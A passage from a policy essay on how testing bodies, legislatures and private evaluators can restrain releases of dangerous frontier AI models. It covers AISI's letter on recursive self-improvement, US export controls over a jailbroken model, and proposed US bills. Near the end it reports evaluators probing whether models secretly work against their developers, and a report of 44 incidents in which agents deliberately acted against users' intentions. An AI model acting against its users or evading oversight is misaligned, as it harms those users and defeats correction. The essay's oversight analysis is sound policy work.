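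AISI could publish its result to put more pressure on the developer. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety in the United States, where government researchers analyse crash tests, share the data with the public and set national standards. AISI can analyse tests of AI models and share the data with the public, but it can't set binding standards.

Publishing a bad result is also likely to affect car buyers more than AI customers. People who read a bad crash-test result may choose another car because they will be sitting in it. A firm that buys an AI model to write software is no more exposed to a virus made with that model than anyone else, so it has little commercial reason to switch. Some readers who want to cause harm might choose the model because of the result. Publication can still embarrass a company and alert officials elsewhere, but if AISI published before the release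 without the developer's consent, the developer might not share its next model.

### Advice to ministers

AISI can also take its concerns to the government. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, did this on 29 November 2026 in their four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The letter was about the direction of the whole industry, not a bad result for one model, but it is the best recent example of what AISI's advice can achieve.

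Much of it concerned recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell drew on AISI's three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organizations, according to Inc. Russia. In August 2026, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model.

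The danger could start well before full autonomy. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems do some of the checking, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn about new abilities late. Signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

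De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were less sure how fast AI would develop. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow development, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, and many of their figures came from the developers' own estimates.

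The next day, Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He read out two passages, including the directors' belief, which they called highly uncertain, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The government published the letter that afternoon.

Burnham's own summary was a little stronger than the passages he read. He told the MPs that recursive self-improvement appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The Straits Times attributed those words to AISI's letter, but in the transcript they are Burnham's. A technical body can lose control of its message once a politician, even a sympathetic one, starts using it.

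Burnham then set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked companies to be open about risks and work with AISI on new standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The standards are part of his plan for an international agreement, but companies acquired no new legal duties that day, and AISI intends the draft standards for the industry to be voluntary.

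It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for the G20, the group of large economies. He told the MPs that his intervention also came from conversations with AI companies, where some people thought governments needed to step in. The letter arrived on a Sunday and featured in his evidence on Monday, so it was probably part of a planned announcement. AISI seems to have given the prime minister a credible public reason to take action he already wanted to take.

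That influence is real, but it depends on who receives the advice. The WSOC-TV article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham with Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same letter would probably have achieved much less in Washington.

Even a sympathetic British minister has few options when a model fails a test. In the example, the minister could call the developer's chief executive and ask for a delay. The company might agree, as OpenAI did when the White House asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen the American government force a competitor's model off the market, which a British minister has no power to do. In September 2026 Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), left new powers possible but did not promise any, telling the committee's chair that the government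 was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

AISI can also warn other parts of the state. It works with Britain's security agencies to prepare for emerging threats, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. If the model in the example were good at hacking instead of biology, the agencies could tell hospitals and banks what to fix first. This could prevent a good deal of harm without the developer's agreement, but the model would stay on sale and its potential victims would have to protect themselves.

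### How the United States restricted Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government went almost straight to the most severe consequence. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from accessing the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

Export controls are meant to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands. American rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when that person is in the United States. This helps explain why the order could cover Anthropic's foreign employees in the country, as the Center for AI Safety noted.

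The controls were a poor fit for the problem. The government was reportedly worried about a jailbreak, which American criminals could use as easily as foreign ones. A company that already checked its customers' nationality could have kept selling the model to every American, including anyone planning an attack.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so its testers and the officials with legal power worked for the same Cabinet secretary. But the centre seems to have had no formal part in the order, and its tests of the model had little influence on the decision.

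A good technical judgement would have been useful. Anthropic admitted that people could jailbreak Fable 5 but said that probably no developer could prevent this completely. It also called the model's safeguards "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". Testers could have checked this claim by measuring how long the same experts took to get past the safeguards of Fable 5 and those of its competitors. Even if the claim had held up, the safeguards might not have been good enough, because a more dangerous model may need better safeguards than any earlier one had.

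The best-argued criticism of the order concerns procedure. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) left open whether the restriction was wise, since that depends on how serious the weakness was. He objected that the government had apparently been caught by surprise and had improvised a heavy-handed response, using powers that were not designed for frontier AI and were potentially open to legal challenge. The result was in effect a licensing system, introduced abruptly and with "no due process for the affected company".

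Due process normally means that a company hears the case against it, can respond, and gets a reasoned decision that it can challenge. Congress exempted export controls from many of the usual rules for agency decisions and much of the usual court review, largely because foreign policy often calls for speed and secrecy. The case for secrecy is plausible for a shipment of missile parts but less convincing for a product already on sale to the public.

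When a jailbreak could spread within hours and a hearing would take weeks, the government could issue an emergency order first and provide a fair procedure afterward. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately, and the airline can then appeal to a separate safety board, which has to decide within 60 days. Anthropic got its model back after 18 days, which is shorter than that limit, but it had no comparable right to an independent review during that time.

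### State laws in California and New York

California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI that work without a national institute. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a *safety framework*, a document that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents. The RAISE Act requires these reports within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

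Neither law requires outside testing. CSIS found that both bills once included such a requirement, but legislators removed it. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Both laws also lack the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that was vetoed.

A bad result from AISI could still have legal consequences in California if it showed that a company had broken its own published rules or misled the public about a catastrophic risk. Suppose the developer in the example had promised not to release any model that gave a novice substantial help with a biological weapon unless its safeguards could withstand 100 hours of expert attack. AISI's six-hour jailbreak would then be good evidence of a violation, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. A developer that had promised only to "take appropriate precautions"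 would be much harder to penalize.

The law therefore puts more legal pressure on companies that make precise promises, which is a serious weakness if the aim is to restrain the least cautious developers. Bullock contrasts these companies with xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, often warns about superintelligence. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand more. New York's financial regulator can write some rules of its own under the RAISE Act, but he doubts that it could regulate Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal department could.

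### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act comes closest to connecting testing with legal power. It covers general-purpose models on the European market, and the European Commission enforces it through the AI Office. The heaviest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. CSIS found that the European rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law.

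If the model in the example were on sale in Europe, the Commission could first demand documents from the developer. It could then evaluate the model if the documents were inadequate or if it needed to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. To do so, it can require access to the model, including its source code. AISI's finding could prompt such an investigation if the institute were free to share it.

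If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose the same maximum fine on a developer that refuses access for an evaluation.

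Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not use these powers to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but not its own enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The AI Office had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos in the spring of 2026, partly because it could not yet fine the company for refusing.

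The Commission does not seem to have used these powers to fine a developer of a general-purpose model or have a model withdrawn. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Act was suited to dealing with the risks of unrestrained AI systems. She has a reasonable case on paper, since the Commission can investigate a model, penalize its developer and have the model taken off the market. But the powers are four months old and apparently unused, so it is hard to tell how quickly officials would act or how willing they would be to confront a large American company.

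The Act also doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so the developer in the example could launch on schedule while officials were still reading its documents. A later order could stop further use of a closed model in Europe, but it couldn't recall weights that the developer had already published.

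## Proposals for a stronger institute

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious plans for stopping a dangerous model before its release. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found that all three had a similar structure. A new regulator in the Department of Commerce would set up an evaluation system for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models. None of the plans is law. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own designs in June.

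Every design has to specify the evaluator's legal basis and funding, whether developers must submit to testing, who can block a release, and what happens if the testers run out of time. In OpenAI's design, the value of the testing depends largely on what happens when time runs out.

### OpenAI's test without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require developers, including those that now share nothing, to submit their models to the American institute for testing before release. But the institute could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without a test result. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to the institute's capacity.

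In the earlier example, 40 testers with two weeks' notice finished testing about 14 of 20 models in time. Under OpenAI's design, the other six could legally go on sale with incomplete tests. A developer could make this outcome more likely for its own model by submitting it in the same week as a rival, or by answering the testers' questions slowly.

American merger law has a partial remedy for stalling. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more information, a new waiting period starts only once the companies have supplied it. The merger can still go ahead if officials take no action by the end of that period, but the companies gain nothing by delaying their answers. A law on AI testing could likewise start the waiting period only when the institute has the release version of the model and a copy without safeguards.

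There is a decent argument for letting developers release a model if the institute misses its testing deadline. If release had to wait for the tests, an understaffed institute would hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones, and a hostile administration could keep a company off the market by not hiring testers. OpenAI's deadline prevents this, but it makes the public bear the whole risk of a late test. A compromise would be to let the institute extend the deadline if its early results were bad.

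Even after a completed test, a developer could release its model whatever the government found. It would have to explain why any remaining risk was appropriately managed, and an outside auditor would check each year whether it had followed its own safety framework. It could also face lawsuits over severe harm, but Khan notes that the blueprint defines neither "severe risk" nor a workable standard of liability. The blueprint would still improve on today by requiring even the least cautious developer to let the government see its model.

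### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic (2026) published its own design, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, eight days after OpenAI. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

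Within six months of the law's passage, these developers would also have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and would publish a review. Anthropic would like a government agency to be able to do this work eventually, but at first the government would mainly read evaluations done by others.

Anthropic offers lawmakers a range of options for enforcement. In one of them, an agency could act on four violations:

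- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- An assessment found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. A developer that rushed its evaluator would be breaking the law, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let it release the model once the deadline passed.

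The framework also lists ways to prevent overreach. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for every remedy and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Adopting both would waste the expertise of an institute like AISI, because the agency could do nothing about a model its scientists were sure was dangerous as long as the reports were in order and the outside evaluator disagreed.

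In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill leaned heavily towards restraining the government. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not have to consider the harm of leaving it on sale.

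The draft also let evaluators certify themselves and gave the department no power to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who criticized the Fable 5 order, warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Hashim thought the bill clearly came from a company that a capricious government had targeted. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge between itself and the administration, but the bill would give every other developer the same protection, including careless ones.

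An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. After the criticism, the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change.

Amodei asked for considerably more on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that his outline included compulsory testing with government authority to block unsafe models, evaluators with employee-like access, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed outsiders would do the testing, and that Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days itself. This difference is expected under the race model, because a long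 wait puts a company at much less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to wait too.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed of the bills began on 4 June 2026 as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft included a voluntary federal programme for testing models and a three-year block on state laws about AI development. The sponsors then split it up so that different committees could consider the parts (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July.

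The FRONTIER Act gives the American institute no role. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license private bodies called *independent verification organizations*. The largest developers would have to hire one and give it access to their records, staff and systems. The verifier would report to the under secretary at least every six months, but the bill doesn't require a new assessment before each release.

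*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes an important objection in its title. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines the under secretary in one sentence and gives the office no budget. The only fees it provides for would cover the cost of registering developers. Yet the under secretary would have to produce three sets of regulations within 180 days, then license verifiers, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. Obernolte wants a much larger budget for the American institute, but the bill gives the institute no money either. Congress could fund both separately, but the under secretary's duties would start whether or not it did.

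The bill's standard of safety is also debatable. A verifier would judge whether, given a developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is sensible in principle, since a model that speeds up medical research may justify more risk than one that writes advertisements. But the verifier would have to weigh possible cures against a possible pandemic, and there is no agreed method for doing that.

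The bill's emergency power is much stronger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers incidents involving weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

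The Secretary would have to tell Congress about an order within three days and publish any final order with reasons. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic could have used that clause to challenge the export controls on Fable 5. The government might have avoided the clause by replying that it was acting on other grounds, such as foreign access to sensitive technology. But the clause would still make it harder for an administration to restrict models without following a set procedure.

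Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, although she says the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three main plans, because it still sets no binding federal safety standards.

### Licences and resident evaluators

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and private verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In July, after the limited preview of GPT-5.6, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. Under a licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to show.

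A licence also changes who benefits from official inaction. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official has to issue an order to stop a model, but under MONITOR a developer has to obtain approval. The approval requirement would bind the least cautious developer more tightly than either company's June framework. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already argued in September that the law should require independent monitors inside all AI companies.

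Since no test can certify a model as safe, the licensing authority would have to decide how much evidence was enough. An administration that disliked a company could keep asking that company for more evidence. Any licensing law therefore needs published standards, a time limit for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the administration.

Of the three plans, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing itself. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

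This draft would give the American institute much more power. The institute could enforce limits on how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or on the resources companies put into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other bill they compared deals so directly with recursive self-improvement, the subject of AISI's November letter to the prime minister.

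Placing resident evaluators at developers would require a lot of staff. Eight at each of five developers would be 40 people, and CAISSI probably has fewer than 70 in all. Working inside a company every day would also increase the risk of capture. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, but they would need time after each move to learn how the new company worked.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. By comparison, only about seven months passed between the first completion of AISI's range The Last Ones and GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on the much harder Zero Energy. The delay is partly realistic, because the government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and starting without them would produce a queue of untested models. The Secretary's emergency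 power would begin almost at once, but until the other measures took effect, the government would depend on voluntary testing to know when to act.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older bill introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would instead create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. That department oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure computers and scientists with security clearances. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. However, the bill doesn't require developers to pass the tests. It leaves permanent rules to a later plan for Congress, so for now it would do more to reveal a careless developer's risks than to restrain the developer.

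Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has proposed going well beyond testing by requiring AI companies to have a federal charter. Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Their boards would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. This deals with the power of company leaders more directly than any test could. But it would also let politicians decide every ten years whether a company could continue to exist, giving them a great deal of power over companies that criticized them.

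The table compares the main designs. The FRONTIER Act appears as introduced in July.

| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What happens if testing is late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The American institute | No one | The developer can release the model |
| Anthropic's June framework | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government body later | An agency, directly or through a court | Giving the evaluator too little time can be a violation |
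| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | The developer can release the model unless the Secretary intervenes |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | The regulator, by refusing approval | The release waits for approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Testing must come before release |

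### Ten days before a launch

Imagine a large American developer plans to launch a model in ten days. Testers have just found that it gives an amateur serious help with a biological weapon. The company says its new filter will block the dangerous answers, but the testers think a determined user could get past it in a day.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, the testers work for the government, so officials learn of the finding immediately. They can argue with the company and warn other agencies. If the company still disagrees, it publishes its reasons and launches on day 10.

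The outcome is less certain under Anthropic's June framework. If the tests were part of an independent evaluation, the evaluator could publish its concerns, and an agency might be able to act. But the relevant violation applies to models "as deployed", so a company could argue that it hadn't committed one yet. Lawmakers who wanted to stop this launch would have to write the rule differently.

Anthropic's October draft would give evaluators 72 hours after completing their assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). If they report on day 3, the department would have a week to prepare its case and persuade a judge that the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The company would probably argue that a weapon someone might take months to build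 isn't an imminent danger. Unless the court acts by day 10, the company could launch the model. If the launch includes publishing the weights, a later ruling couldn't recover them.

The FRONTIER Act also gives the verifier 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Commerce Secretary can act without going to court. Suppose the Secretary hears about the finding on day 3, gives the company a few days to respond, and on day 9 serves a provisional order that stops the launch. The company asks for a hearing the next day, and the Secretary has to decide by day 40. The provisional order expires at most a week after that decision, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

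Until there is a final order, the company can challenge a provisional one in court only on constitutional grounds. It could therefore lose more than a month of sales because of a mistake. The Secretary also chooses who hears the company's objection, so the company wouldn't get the independent review that a grounded airline gets. But the Secretary doesn't have to act, and could let the launch go ahead despite the verifier's warning, either because the danger didn't seem imminent or to avoid upsetting the company.

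Under MONITOR, the company would still need the regulator's approval, and the regulator could refuse if it believed the testers. Under SAFE AI, resident evaluators might have found the problem weeks earlier, before the company's staff began using the model, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release if the company didn't fix the problem. The earlier discovery may matter as much as the legal power, because a company with six weeks to improve a filter has less reason to resist than one with ten days.

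The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, but only if the incident happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The testers' discovery wouldn't count, so the department would have to wait for the model to do something dangerous in the real world.

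### Large incumbents and careless newcomers

Critics of these proposals suspect that the biggest companies want rules that would burden their competitors. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many industry leaders sincerely believe their warnings about safety. But in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The article cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are just over four months behind closed American ones. A rule that delayed open-weight models, or made them expensive to release, would be worth a lot to the companies selling closed ones.

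Compliance costs can have this effect even if nobody intends it. If audits, lawyers and extra security cost $25 million a year, a company with $25 billion in revenue pays 0.1% of it, while one with $500 million pays 5%. Exempting small companies helps, but Khan compares the remaining requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it enters the frontier.

The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this problem by giving the heaviest duties to the biggest companies. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. The figures include affiliates, so a company couldn't easily avoid the requirement by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary. If anything, the requirement would favor smaller competitors.

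But it has the same problem as a rule that binds only the leaders, because the least cautious developer may not be one of the largest. A company just below the threshold would mostly have to follow a safety framework it had written itself and pay for a yearly audit of its compliance. A laboratory funded by investors, with less than $50 million in revenue over three years, would be exempt even from these requirements, however much it spent on training. Anthropic's June framework would cover such a laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion a year and its model used enough computing power.

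The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, 10²⁶ calculations, is also ten times Anthropic's. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even though better methods may let developers train dangerous models with less computing power. The Secretary's emergency power covers every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue. However, this power is of little use against a danger nobody has found, and no verifier would be inspecting the smaller companies.

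Probably the best argument for having a public institute do the testing is that it could give the same test to every model that might be dangerous, whether it came from a small, careless newcomer or the market leader, and the taxpayer would pay. A start-up would have to share its model and fix serious problems, but it wouldn't need to hire an expensive verifier.

### Whether federal law should replace state law

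A national standard is attractive because developers sell the same model in every state, and following 50 different sets of rules would cost them money without necessarily making anyone safer. OpenAI's blueprint proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the common elements of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois and then stop states from regulating the same risks (*preemption*).

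The danger is that the old rules could disappear before the new ones work. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until the end of June to write the main regulations, and developers would have until January 2028 to publish their safety frameworks. The largest developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first licensed one was ready to take clients. If a verifier was ready in September 2027, the requirement would begin in September 2028, and the first report could come six months later.

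The bill's text doesn't postpone preemption until then. Lawyers could argue about whether "new" obligations include those in existing laws, but uncertainty alone might discourage a state from enforcing those laws. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that, as written, its preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

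States also want to go further than their current laws. In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations calling for baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California couldn't adopt most of these measures if Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

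The politics have changed quickly. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organizations asked the Senate for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add further requirements. By December, none of the three main federal plans would override stronger state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described SAFE AI as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

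A federal floor gives up some uniformity, but it protects the public if the federal regulator is weak or an administration stops enforcing the law. It may also make a strict federal rule easier to negotiate, because a company that wants a single national rule has a reason to support one that leaves the states less to add.

Passing any of these bills will be hard. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the American law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities that take over in January 2027 to press for safety rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain because of divided government. President Trump can veto a bill, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes him as writing in September that strong regulation would drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy".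 Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a bill with one Republican sponsor would need many more Republican votes.

### A statutory institute in Britain

Britain has a stronger institute than the United States but a much less developed plan for its legal powers. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later, neither change has happened.

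In September 2026, the Commons business committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, but the government has not committed to new powers. Andy Burnham's plan for an international agreement gives AISI no power over a developer that rejects the agreed standards.

A British law could strengthen AISI in stages. The simplest version would put its existence, its duties and its right to publish into statute, so that a minister couldn't close it or silence it without going back to Parliament. The Climate Change Committee, which advises on Britain's emissions targets, has had this kind of protection since 2008. It can't enforce its advice, but the government has to answer its annual progress reports in Parliament. A similar duty would have forced ministers to respond to AISI's November letter even if they had found it unwelcome.

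That would make AISI harder to ignore, but a careless developer could still refuse to give it a model. A second stage would require developers to give AISI their models before releasing them in Britain. A third would let a minister suspend a release on AISI's advice, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Ministers have no such power over dangerous models now, although the National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives them a comparable power to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a British AI company.

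If AISI were put on a statutory footing, it would lose some of the speed and flexibility it has because its formal duties are few. Giving the minister the power to suspend a release would limit this loss, since AISI's staff could continue to work mainly as scientists. They would still have to defend their results in court when a company disagreed.

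## Private evaluators and industry standards bodies

Two of the three main American plans would leave testing to private organizations, and in autumn 2026 companies began giving such organizations access without waiting for a law. If private testers can restrain company leaders, governments may not need stronger institutes.

Private oversight could take three forms. A company can invite a nonprofit evaluator to examine its models, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do on their own. A law can require a company to hire a licensed private verifier, much as listed companies must hire an accountant to audit their books. Or the industry can pay for a standards body that tests every company's models against common rules.

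### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information, and METR can tell readers what kind was removed and whether it agrees. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR's access as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

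OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The table draws on the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Anthropic can remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
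| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can talk to and can ask it to remove confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a broader second study is not settled |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
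| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some |

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate, which a truly independent investigation would not allow. AISI's investigations would not be truly independent by that standard either.

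Apollo did win some protection. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing it. But if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the inspectors whom regulators keep inside the largest banks. But a bank can't dismiss its inspectors, and no law requires Anthropic to keep METR. OpenAI's project with Apollo will end after four months and its project with Transluce after six weeks, unless OpenAI agrees to extend them. OpenAI intends to bring Transluce back for about eight weeks in early 2027.

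Private evaluators can currently examine some things that the institutes mostly can't. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

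Private evaluators are also less exposed to political orders. On 22 September METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, a model that AISI reportedly could not test in advance because of the White House's request. In June, after officials had halted the American centre's reports on models, METR published a similar summary for GPT-5.6 Sol.

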